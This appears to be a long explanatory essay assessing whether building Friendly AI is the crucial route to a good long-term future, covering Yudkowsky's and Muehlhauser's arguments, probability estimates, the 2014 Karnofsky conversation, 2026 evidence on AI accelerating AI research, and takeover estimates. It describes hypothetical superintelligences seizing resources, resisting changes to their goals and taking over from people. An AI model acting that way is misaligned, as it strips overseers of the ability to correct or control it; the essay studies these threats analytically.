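# Judging whether building Friendly AI is the crucial solution for the long-term future

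## What Friendly AI is and what makes a solution crucial

Friendly AI is a superintelligence whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field, including science, strategy and social skill. No existing system fully fits that description. The term "Friendly AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its proponents have often claimed that building Friendly AI matters more than any other way of securing the long-term future, because such a superintelligence could deal with the other dangers too. Whether they are right depends partly on facts about technology and partly on what they mean by a crucial solution.

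Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined a Friendly AI as one that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. He left open how the builders might achieve this; copying the human instinct for friendship would be one design among many. He briefly summarized the conduct he had in mind as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but warned that the phrase would make sense to his fellow humans and not to a young AI. His glossary also applies the term to the field of research and to any AI designed to be Friendly. That last use can mislead, because well-intentioned designers can fail, and the large claims about the future hold only for an AI that really is Friendly.

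He also wanted the property to survive any increase in the machine's power. A cautious accountant planning a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much. Yudkowsky argued that designers of Friendly AI should think like the engineer and plan for an AI that rewrites its own code, goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within weeks or hours, and no longer depends on human cooperation. He thought this was both the most likely course of events and the most demanding. He believed locks and restraints would be useless against such a machine: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." His model was Gandhi, who was free to become evil but didn't want to because it would have made people worse off.

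An Unfriendly AI is a superintelligence with any other goals, whether or not it is hostile. Many machines are neither Friendly nor Unfriendly. *Friendly AI*, a 2015 glossary entry by Yudkowsky, gives the example of a "genie" that considers only short-term objectives. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, an older entry on the wiki of Less Wrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, adds systems too weak to count as superintelligences and question-answering machines that do not push the world strongly in any direction. Some alternatives to Friendly AI, such as "tool AI" that advises people without pursuing goals of its own, also fall into neither category.

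### Why someone has to design the goals

Human motives evolved over a very long time, and Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that anything so intricate will not appear in source code by accident. By that reasoning, a machine will not come to resent its makers the way machines do in films, or become kind once it is clever enough, unless something puts those motives there.

In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom make the second point more generally. They describe intelligence as skill at finding plans, which can serve any goal. They add that almost any goal gives a machine reason to preserve itself, improve itself and gather resources. Suppose a machine's only aim is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unproved when they wrote. More computers would help, and computers need matter and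 energy. People depend on the same matter and energy and would object to losing them, so the machine can conclude, without any ill will, that people are an obstacle.

This shows that a brilliant mind with terrible goals is possible, and that an innocent-sounding goal is no protection. It does not show how often real builders would produce such a mind. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* goes further and holds that the vast majority of possible superintelligences would be Unfriendly, but engineers do not pick minds at random, so that proportion is a weak guide to what they will make. The safer conclusion is that a good outcome depends on somebody getting the right goals into the machine.

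Listing the goals would probably not work. Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagine the ancient Greeks facing the same task and permanently building their own values into the machines, including their acceptance of slavery. They instead suggest a procedure for working out what people would value if they knew more and were wiser. Yudkowsky's 2001 design was similar in spirit. It separated the content of Friendliness (which decisions are right) from its acquisition (the ability to learn which are right) and its structure (wanting to learn). He thought that only structure was a problem unique to Friendly AI, and that a machine that had it could repair its programmers' mistakes about the other two.

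### How the term relates to "alignment"

Researchers now mostly use the term "AI alignment" rather than "Friendly AI". A contributor to the discussion thread *When was the term AI alignment coined* recalls that MIRI's drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and used "aligned AI" by 20 November. The same contributor remembers the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposing the word "alignment". Another contributor asked Russell, who said he had not coined it. Yudkowsky's reference entry *AI alignment*, last updated in February 2025, describes the subject as developing advanced machine intelligences so "that running them produces good outcomes in the real world", and lists "Friendly AI" among the other terms for the same problem.

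The match is close but not exact, because many people use "alignment" for something narrower. *AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* separates "aimability" (getting an AI to do what its developer or user intends) from "goalcraft" (choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes). According to the essay, almost all technical work on alignment is about aimability. Friendly AI requires both. A superintelligence that faithfully served a tyrant would be aimable but still Unfriendly, so progress on alignment in the narrow sense is progress on only part of what Yudkowsky asked for.

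### Existential risk and expected value

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of what humanity could have become. The definition is Bostrom's, and Yudkowsky adopted it in 2001. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if billions of people lived under it. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define such a catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value. These definitions can differ, since an event that cuts the chance of a splendid future from 80% to 10% destroys most of the expected value but leaves that future possible. MacAskill and Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), argue that existential risk is not the only thing that matters in the long run, because many actions can improve the long-term future in other ways. They think focusing only on existential risk would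 make sense if the likely futures were all either extremely good or nearly worthless.

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Yudkowsky gives an example of how people go wrong when they skip the multiplication. One policy has a 95% chance of carrying a 90% existential risk, and a supposed 5% chance of avoiding existential risk altogether. The other carries a certain 20% risk. Someone who finds every existential risk equally unacceptable may prefer the first policy, because only it offers a chance of avoiding the risk entirely. But its overall risk is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, more than four times that of the second. Stakes enter the calculation in the same way. Yudkowsky compares an AI that controls city traffic, affecting a few million lives, to one with power over billions. By strict arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of the second scenario matters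 as much as certainty of the first. He does not follow the arithmetic strictly, but concludes that decisions should account for relative stakes as well as relative probabilities.

### Three senses of "crucial"

A solution is crucial when the long-term outcome depends on it, and there are three different things a person may mean by that.

One way a solution can be crucial is by being necessary, meaning that no other solution would suffice. If a large asteroid were on course for Earth, deflecting it would be necessary in this sense, though it would do nothing about pandemics. Finding one alternative that works is enough to refute a claim of necessity.

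Another is generality, meaning that the solution would solve the other problems too. Friendly AI is an obvious candidate, since a superintelligence with good goals could presumably use its abilities against disease, war and dangerous technology. But a general solution may not be necessary, since humanity might also survive by halting AI and handling its other problems one at a time, more slowly and with greater losses.

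Marginal priority is the claim that the next unit of money or work does most good here. It depends on how much difference that unit makes, which the size of the problem does not settle. Imagine one danger with a 30% chance of ending civilisation and a thousand researchers already at work on it, so that one more lowers the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point. A second danger has a 3% chance and five researchers, and one more lowers the risk by a hundredth of a point. The extra researcher does ten times as much good on the smaller danger. (The figures are invented, but crowded and neglected fields both exist.)

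Writers on Friendly AI often slide from one sense of "crucial" to another. In 2001 Yudkowsky began with generality, writing that success with Friendly AI "will assist us in handling any future problems". He then argued that safe AI would reduce the risk from nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the risk from AI, and concluded that "Friendly AI is thus the best challenge to confront first". This is a good reason to want Friendly AI to come before nanotechnology, but it doesn't show how likely the work is to succeed or what an extra year of it would achieve, and a claim about where to put effort needs both. Elsewhere in the chapter he partly addresses this by arguing that growing computing power makes AI easier to build without making Friendliness any easier, so delay does not help.

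Muehlhauser and Bostrom move just as quickly from one claim to another. They argue that Friendly AI is necessary, as their title suggests, because keeping a dangerous AI locked up would require humans to outwit a superhuman intelligence, and even a team that succeeded would soon have less careful competitors. They also write that a Friendly AI could "not only avert catastrophe" but do "enormous good", which is much closer to a claim of generality. They end by calling for more research. Each of these claims may be true, but accepting one doesn't give a reader grounds for accepting the others.

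### The biggest danger and the best solution

The clearest case for keeping these questions apart came from a 2011 survey that asked Less Wrong users which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. *2011 Survey Results* counted 1,090 people, of whom 194 (17.8%) chose an engineered pandemic, 180 (16.5%) chose unfriendly AI and 151 (13.9%) chose nuclear war. One reader thought this looked bad for the Singularity Institute, whose whole purpose was Friendly AI, because so many respondents had read Yudkowsky's essays. Others replied that Friendly AI might still be the best way to fight the remaining risks. Somebody asked how unfriendly AI could be too weak to kill everyone if Friendly AI was powerful enough to save them.

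A participant answered with four premises:

1. If nobody develops superhuman AI before 2100, other problems kill everyone in 2100.
2. If Unfriendly AI comes before Friendly AI, it kills everyone.
3. If Friendly AI comes before Unfriendly AI and before 2100, it saves everyone.
4. Friendly AI is not particularly harder to build than the unfriendly kind.

The premises are consistent, and the questioner conceded the point. Without intervention, something other than AI will destroy this world, so Unfriendly AI is not its main danger, but only Friendly AI can save it.

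Invented numbers show how different the answers to the two questions can be. Suppose that without any work on Friendliness, there is a 10% chance that somebody builds an Unfriendly AI before 2100 and a 90% chance that other problems wipe out humanity in that year. The chance of survival is then zero. A perfect ban on Unfriendly AI would remove a tenth of the danger, but the chance of survival would still be zero because the other problems would kill everyone in 2100. A research programme with a 20% chance of producing Friendly AI in time would raise the chance of survival to 20%. Ranking solutions by the size of the danger they address would put this programme near the bottom. Yudkowsky's position in 2001 was somewhat similar. He called Friendly AI the best challenge to confront first, while noting that badly programmed superintelligence was fourth of eleven on Bostrom's list of sudden extinctions,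 ordered by probability.

The example proves that the combination is possible, but it does not show that the real world is like this, and it depends heavily on two premises. One is about how difficult Friendliness is. Yudkowsky predicted in 2001 that even a project in a hurry would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, last substantially updated in 2014, instead argues that Friendliness makes the problem significantly harder, because Friendly AI is a much narrower target than AI. If that is correct, an attempt at Friendly AI may well produce unFriendly AI.

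Whether the attempt is still worth making depends on the premise about 2100. Let *f* be the probability that a superintelligence, once built, turns out Friendly, and *s* the probability of a good long-term future if nobody builds one. Building one improves the odds only when *f* is greater than *s*. In the example, *s* is zero, so even a small *f* is enough. If *f* were 50% and *s* were 80%, building one would cut the chance of a good future from 80% to 50%.

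Another participant in the thread pointed out that timing also matters. If Friendly AI is fifty years away and other catastrophes could well strike within ten or twenty, people must deal with those catastrophes by other means, or nobody will survive to finish Friendly AI. So Friendly AI could be both necessary and general without being the best use of the next year's money.

Judging the claim for Friendly AI therefore has to start with writing out the case and every assumption it rests on, because a premise like the deadline of 2100 can decide the matter unnoticed. The next step is to ask which danger is likely to strike first and what would end the others, and then to compare Friendly AI with rival solutions to test whether it is necessary. There is little point in estimating what more work on Friendly AI would change until this is done. Some harder questions about value and doubt would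 still remain: what people's intuitive care about outcomes is worth as evidence, whether people who might never exist count, and how to decide when the probabilities are guesses.

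## Writing out the case and the assumptions it rests on

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser published a compact version of the case for Friendly AI, in a footnote to a post he wrote for MIRI. The post asked whether Friendly AI research was a good form of effective altruism, the attempt to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or work. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher whose doctoral dissertation dealt with the importance of the far future, had suggested the argument in private. Muehlhauser was careful to add that Beckstead "didn't necessarily endorse" it. Slightly reworded, it goes like this:

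1. To a first approximation, humanity's future is all that matters.
2. That future depends on how machine intelligence unfolds much more than on anything else.
3. So there is a very strong presumption in favour of any project that makes machine intelligence unfold better.
4. Friendly AI research is the most promising way to do that.
5. So there is a very strong presumption in favour of Friendly AI research.

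The conclusion is that Friendly AI research should have priority at the margin. It leaves open whether the research is necessary and how generally the conclusion applies. The argument also concerns humanity as a whole, so it doesn't settle whether MIRI should try to build a Friendly AI itself. Muehlhauser was less confident than Yudkowsky that it should, and hoped MIRI would never have to.

### Which steps are factual

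The first step mixes facts with values. Beckstead's factual claims are that humanity or its descendants could last for billions or trillions of years, and that some of what people do now will permanently change how that time goes. To conclude that this is "all that matters", a reader must also accept two claims that no observation could settle: that future lives count, and that a small chance of an enormous good is worth its full expected value.

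Accepting this whole step does not establish that people should focus on AI, or even on existential risk. Beckstead concluded that people should look for lasting improvements in humanity's general direction, which he called trajectory changes. Preventing extinction is a very large one. A modest permanent improvement in social norms would be worth less but might be much easier to bring about. Muehlhauser gives a deliberately far-fetched example of how ordinary charity could compete. Curing iodine deficiency in India might produce thousands of extra first-rate thinkers two generations later, and they might steer the world through a dangerous century.

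The second step is a factual claim about causes. Muehlhauser thought that superintelligence was probably inevitable unless a catastrophe stopped science first, and that once it existed, its values could override every other trend. He compared humanity's position to launching a probe at distant solar systems that will soon be out of reach forever. Nothing people do on Earth will affect those systems unless it changes the contents of the probe.

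Muehlhauser says only that the third step follows "informally", and it has a gap, because an outcome can be highly sensitive to something that nobody knows how to steer. Next month's weather, for example, is very sensitive to today's air currents, but that is no reason to disturb the air when we can't predict the effect. The presumption also covers any project that improves matters, however slightly, so it is no reason to rank a project that helps a little above a malaria programme that helps a lot. That comparison requires estimates of how much each would help.

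The fourth step covers part of this. It is also factual, and compares Friendly AI research with every other way of influencing machine intelligence. Muehlhauser called it the most dubious and least explored part of the argument. The alternatives he listed included research on AI strategy, better technological forecasting, and spreading careful reasoning generally. The evidence for this step concerns what additional work achieves, and needs separate treatment.

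The second step needs the closest look first, because it is where AI gets its special status. Four unstated assumptions lie behind it or behind the move from it to Friendly AI:

- Superintelligence is possible, and people will build it soon enough for work done now to matter.
- A single system, or the values in such systems generally, will outweigh all other influences on the future.
- Unless somebody makes a special effort, those values will be bad for humanity.
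- What the builders choose early on will last.

These assumptions can fail separately, and each failure undermines the case in a different way. If superintelligence is two centuries off, present-day research will probably be obsolete before anyone can use it. If no system or set of values comes to dominate, AI will be one large influence among several, as electricity was. If machines dominate but turn out well without special effort, the future does depend on AI, but Friendly AI research adds little. If people can still correct early mistakes decades later, there is less reason to hurry.

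### The 2014 conversation

On 16 January 2014, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met Holden Karnofsky, who had helped start the charity evaluator GiveWell, to find out what he thought about existential risk. Karnofsky accepted for the sake of argument that the far future could be worth an astronomical number of lives (transcript in Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014). He thought the claim very questionable, but granting it let the three look for disagreements about how the world works.

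Karnofsky drew a curve of living standards and human control over the environment, which stayed flat for most of history and rose sharply after the Industrial Revolution. He said the curve must keep rising for a long time if humanity is to reach the stars, and nobody fully understands what started the rise. Any disaster on an unprecedented scale might therefore end it permanently, even if most people survived. For this reason, he saw little point in separating existential risks from "global catastrophic risks", a broader class that includes disasters humanity would probably survive. Yudkowsky objected that a catastrophe with a 90% chance of ending humanity's prospects is ninety times as bad as one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky agreed with the arithmetic, but argued that dangers such as engineered pandemics mostly threaten enormous damage short of extinction, and that estimates of the small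 chance of extinction are poor. Yudkowsky did not dispute this view of pandemics and climate change.

They disagreed about what the rest of the route looks like. Yudkowsky drew a path that forks into business as usual and "something weird happens", meaning an event with no current counterpart, such as an AI that rapidly improves itself. He said that people who worry most about existential risk expect both the events that ruin humanity and the events that carry it to the stars to lie on the weird branch. He described Karnofsky as expecting most of the route to run through business as usual, with disaster being some interruption to it.

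Karnofsky accepted this only in part. He expected plateaus, disruptions and jumps, and thought one of the jumps would probably be artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. When Muehlhauser suggested that they disagreed about how much anyone can work out about the future, Karnofsky called this their main disagreement. "The track record of visualizing where it's all going is really bad," he said, whereas people who did good things without a plan had brought humanity a long way. He wanted to list possible disruptions, look into all of them, and meanwhile keep the curve going up.

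Yudkowsky answered with a story in which GiveWell's donors help to end malaria in Africa, government there improves, and the whole planet grows rich, but then an AI undergoes an intelligence explosion overnight and turns the Earth into something nobody values. Karnofsky replied that a richer world would be less likely to end that way, because wealth gives more people the freedom to think about odd problems, and that MIRI itself could hardly have existed without it. Muehlhauser feared that faster growth would instead raise the risk. Many teams can work on powerful AI at the same time, but the theory of Friendly AI has to be developed one step after another, so growth could speed up the dangerous work more than the safe work.

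### Why the shape of the path matters

Let *q* be the chance that the long-term outcome depends on the values of a superintelligence. Invented figures can show how much the case depends on *q*. Suppose a general project, aimed at health, wealth and peace, raises the chance of a good future by 1 percentage point if the world continues much as it has, but by only 0.1 points if a superintelligence's values determine the outcome. An AI project adds nothing in the first case and 1 point in the second.

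| Chance that superintelligence decides the outcome (*q*) | Gain from the general project | Gain from the AI project |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 points | 0.10 points |
| 50% | 0.55 points | 0.50 points |
| 90% | 0.19 points | 0.90 points |

The two projects break even when *q* is about 53%. An adviser who puts *q* at 10% should treat AI as one item on a long list, which is roughly what Karnofsky was doing. For an adviser who puts it at 90%, general good works are nearly irrelevant, and it makes sense to treat AI as a separate subject with its own experts and budget. The two advisers could want the same future and be equally good at arithmetic, and still disagree because they estimate *q* differently.

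The figures also depend on whether wealth helps the world deal with AI. If Karnofsky is right that it does, and the general project adds 0.5 points in the superintelligence case, its total gain at a *q* of 90% rises from 0.19 to 0.55, which makes it a serious competitor. If Muehlhauser is right and growth subtracts 0.2 points in that case, the total is slightly below zero.

Karnofsky's doubt about foresight applies to the other column. A *q* of 90% is no use to a donor who cannot tell which AI projects help. His doubt does not make AI ordinary, but it can leave someone who accepts the second step with no way to act on it. He still told the others that existential risks looked short of funding and that he expected to support work on them.

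### Multiplying the assumptions

An earlier critic, Alexander Kruel, a German participant on Less Wrong, questioned whether the case had enough support in his 2010 post *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (SIAI was the Singularity Institute). He could follow most of the individual arguments but could not judge estimates that depended on other estimates, and he asked where the data for any of them came from. He called the result a "castle in the air" and wrote that a set of beliefs may be perfectly consistent and still be fiction. He also asked why well-known people in the field, such as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the economist Robin Hanson, were not raising the alarm.

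Putting numbers on the assumptions shows why this is a worry. Suppose a cautious reader thinks there is an 80% chance that people build superintelligence in time for current work to matter. If they do, the chance that machine values settle the future is 60%. If that is so, there is a 50% chance that the default values are bad, then a 70% chance that early choices last, and finally a 30% chance that Friendly AI research is the best available response. None of these figures is extreme, but the chance that the entire story is true is

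0.80 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.30 ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

If the reader takes ten percentage points off each estimate, the answer falls to 1.7%. Adding ten points to each raises it to 12%. Nobody can claim to know such things to within ten points, so the same reader could get answers that differ by a factor of seven depending on their mood. The research may still be a good idea at these odds, since a 5% chance of affecting something immense may be worth a great deal, but how far to trust that kind of calculation is a separate problem.

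Multiplying the probabilities can also make the case look less likely than it is. Each probability has to be estimated as if the earlier assumptions were true, which people tend to forget when they consider the assumptions one at a time. If machines have come to control the future, they are very capable, and very capable machines may also be good at stopping anyone from altering their goals. The fourth probability should then be higher than it would be in isolation. A long list of assumptions can also hide that some of them could come true in several ways.

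A reply in the comments on Kruel's post, evidently by Yudkowsky, took this second line. It argued that Kruel had treated rapid self-improvement by AI as an unsupported premise, when it was the conclusion of many "disjunctive" arguments, any one of which would be enough to establish it. The reply added that people can't avoid the question by suspending judgement, because they have to act on some estimate, and that those who find the subject hard to judge should account for that difficulty in the probability they assign.

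Machine values might come to determine the future through a sudden intelligence explosion, through billions of cheap copies taking over most work, or through a slow handover of decisions to systems that perform better than people. If each route has a 30% chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A critic who considers only the explosion would put 30% into the chain and get an answer less than half as large. But the routes are probably not independent, because all three require machines that are capable enough. The more correlated they are, the closer the true figure is to 30%.

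In 2012 Muehlhauser gave a fuller answer of this kind to Karnofsky, who had argued that the Institute's plans depended on too many things happening together. He said the case did not require a "hard takeoff", in which AI leaps far past human ability in a very short time, and reduced it to four claims. The first is that machines will eventually do most tasks, because people can copy and modify them so easily. The second is that machines will not necessarily do what people like. The third is that people can improve the odds. The fourth is that people should act now, because the problems may take decades to solve and the change could be abrupt. To show how abrupt, he noted that if the hardware is ready before the software, the world could go from one such AI to ten billion as fast as it can copy files.

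This version is sturdier. If the four claims have chances of 90%, 80%, 70% and 70%, their product is about 35%, seven times the earlier 5%. But part of the improvement comes from changing the conclusion. The "things people can do" in Muehlhauser's list include limiting what machines can do and getting developers to cooperate, as well as designing good goals. Someone who accepts all four claims should take AI seriously as a danger, but concluding that Friendly AI is the crucial solution also requires the doubtful fourth step of the 2013 argument.

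### How near superintelligence looks in late 2026

There is now some of the data Kruel asked for on the first assumption. The most important comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal records. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving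 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) has a fuller list of the figures.

These results bear on the argument because the classic reason for expecting superintelligence soon is that AI will speed up AI development. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works through what a doubling would imply. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and has not seen the unredacted version. In her simple model, a system's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. For the total to reach four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast as before.

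Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Under a range of assumptions, Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times as much. She raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. That is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report. She writes that if the process is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

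The squaring makes this model very sensitive to its starting point. Before any adjustment for used-up ideas, replacing 2 with METR's low figure of 1.3 gives an increase in labour of about 2.6 times, while the high figure of 3 gives 25 times. The lower end would still be a remarkable change in how research is done, but a much weaker reason to expect a runaway process next year.

There are other reasons to be cautious about METR's estimate. It rests on a benchmark index, and reasonable choices of method for that index give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Models are also nearing the top scores on the benchmarks. When models from all developers are included, the acceleration is only 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take METR's judgement partly on trust. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions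 to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that this could change soon.

Still, not all the evidence comes from one company. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April by a research group that tracks AI trends, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR's figure also doesn't look like forecasters finding what they expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck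 to further acceleration over the next year.

Some people who know the field well have drawn drastic conclusions. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, formerly led alignment work at OpenAI and has just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Wells reported in *Driverless* (2026) that Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". A few days later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about a third if developers do not slow down. These are one expert's judgements, and there are no past cases of superintelligence to check them against. But Kruel's question about why nobody prominent was worried no longer applies.

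### The sceptics

The best-known opposing view is in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They reject the habit, shared by enthusiasts and pessimists, of treating AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they compare their position with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, and explain why a middle ground is hard to find. This repeats the 2014 disagreement between the familiar path and the weird one.

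Narayanan has since applied the view, in a Substack post, to figures Anthropic published on how much of its work AI can do. He distinguishes six things that people tend to conflate: delegating a task, automating it, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), and an intelligence explosion. Each can happen without the next. His main precedent is programming. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers, output has risen only moderately, and it is unclear whether users are much better off. He expects the same elsewhere, because once people understand a task well enough to specify it, they can hand it to AI, which leaves them with the vague but essential work between such tasks.

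METR's findings count against part of Narayanan's argument. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast and AI is the main reason, then automation has sped up progress there, a connection he warned against assuming. The findings don't affect the rest of his series, because progress could double in speed whether or not it runs into a human bottleneck next year. He also argues that researchers can measure their output easily but can recognise real progress only in hindsight, so they may improve the wrong thing. This is a fair criticism of any estimate built on benchmark scores, and METR itself says the link between its figures and wider real-world ability is uncertain.

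Other sceptics question the timing or the importance of the explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam denies that it is imminent. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Smith doubts that discussions of AI safety should revolve around it. These objections need not weaken the case for Friendly AI, because a machine that is developed slowly can still have the wrong goals. Muehlhauser said in 2012 that the danger did not depend on a sudden takeoff.

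In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) helps sort out these disputes by separating three claims that are usually made together: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the ablest humans, and those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each claim combines a direction with a speed. The evidence from 2026 is good on the direction of the first claim and fair on its speed. The second rests mostly on extrapolation. The third, which comes closest to Muehlhauser's "depends more than on anything else", has very little direct evidence because such systems do not exist. A reader who gave the first assumption a 50% probability in 2013 has good reason to raise it a lot, but much less reason to change their estimates of the other three assumptions.

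### Dominance, default outcomes and persistence

Yudkowsky's early writing described a single machine pulling far ahead of everyone, but progress in 2026 involves several competing companies. METR's figure for Anthropic is about 1.9 on the index, compared with 1.4 for all developers. The gap might mean that one company is pulling ahead, but METR offers two more mundane explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Christiano worries that powerful systems, or the methods for building them, would leak or be stolen because the companies' security is too weak. If that happened, several groups could quickly end up with superintelligence.

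That would undermine the picture of one machine in charge, but the second step of the argument does not strictly need a single machine in charge. Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and making the decisions, while people who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Many machines could meet that definition, whether they have similar goals or have different goals and bargain with one another while leaving people out. The assumption would fail if people and their institutions kept enough power to matter, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

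People have always disagreed about whether the default outcome is bad. Karnofsky said in 2014 that he thought general AI, if it came, was overwhelmingly likely to be a good thing, while Yudkowsky put the probability of disaster above 50%. Christiano's recent estimates lie between the two. He put the risk of a takeover within a year at nearer 10% than 1%, and "significantly more" than 10% if developers go at full speed. He also gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence if developers go at full speed. If nearly all the takeover risk comes from superintelligence, these estimates imply at least a 30% chance of a takeover if superintelligence is built. He also thinks that no single current method has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

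Present-day models offer only weak evidence about whether the default outcome is bad. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A model too weak to take over reveals little about what a stronger one would do, so the assumption that the default is bad still rests mainly on argument, including the point that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to acquire resources. The case doesn't require the default to be very bad, though, because a 30% chance of losing everything leaves plenty of room for improvement.

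Early choices persist only if nobody can undo them. At present they don't last long, because developers replace their models every few months and can retrain or withdraw one that behaves badly. They would start to persist when people lost that ability, which is how Christiano defines a takeover. From then on, a machine's reasons for protecting its goals would help preserve whatever goals it had, good or bad, and early choices would persist as they do in Muehlhauser's probe analogy.

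Narayanan puts the danger point in nearly the same place. He argues that people can stay in control as AI grows more capable, as long as they can oversee and correct its development at enough points, which is why he values the human bottleneck. He thinks people could lose control if AI improved AI in a fully closed loop, without them. He would rather governments regulate that loop directly than limit computing power or superintelligence.

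## Judging which danger comes first and what would end the others

Even if superintelligence will eventually decide the future, something else could ruin it first. Nuclear weapons already exist, and engineering a disease may not require any further breakthrough in AI. Supporters of Friendly AI usually answer that dealing with superintelligence early would take care of the other dangers, whereas superintelligence would remain a danger even if the others were dealt with first.

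### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) contains an early version of this argument. He assumes that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to take that risk at some point. But people may be able to influence how many other risks they take as well. His example is advanced nanotechnology, which armies or terrorists might use to wipe out intelligent life on Earth. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can help remove that threat, whereas if nanotechnology comes first, people must survive it and then superintelligence too.

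Suppose the chance of ruin is 20% from nanotechnology and 30% from superintelligence (both figures are invented). If superintelligence comes first, humanity's chance of avoiding ruin is 70%. If nanotechnology comes first, it is 0.80 × 0.70, or 56%.

Bostrom concludes that the overall risk is probably lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". But care takes time, and the calculation above leaves this out by assuming a 30% risk from superintelligence in both orders. If researchers used the extra years to bring that risk below 12.5%, facing nanotechnology first would be the better order. The delay could also increase the risk, however. Bostrom lists very powerful computers among the likely products of nanotechnology, and in Yudkowsky's view these would speed up AI but not Friendliness. If they raised the risk from superintelligence to 50%, humanity's chance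 of surviving both dangers would fall to 40%.

Bostrom expects superintelligence to develop nanotechnology quickly, along with advanced weapons, so the argument needs a superintelligence that will actively stop people from misusing what it invents. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, rather than a machine that escapes control. On that view, a superintelligence that obediently helped every customer would make the nanotechnology problem worse. Only one that was Friendly in Yudkowsky's full sense would solve it.

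In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser generalized the point about order. He argued that dealing with synthetic biology or nanotechnology gives us only a few years or decades before the next dangerous technology arrives, whereas a Friendly AI could prevent every other existential catastrophe for billions of years. This asymmetry holds only if we deal with AI by building a Friendly one. A treaty that reliably stopped everyone from building superintelligence would also end the risk from AI, but it would do nothing about engineered disease.

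Muehlhauser added that AI was probably the first existential risk humanity would face, though he admitted that he could fit only a tiny fraction of his evidence into a blog post. The evidence he gave is more about whether AI could kill everyone than about when the danger would come. He argued that enough people would probably survive a nuclear war or an engineered plague, some of them in bunkers, to keep the species going, but a superintelligence that saw people as a threat to its goals could search for the survivors.

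### What lasting safety is worth

Muehlhauser's asymmetry depends mostly on the words "for billions of years". In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad shows how much, using a simple model from the philosopher Toby Ord. Thorstad is a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and a critic of the idea that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important.

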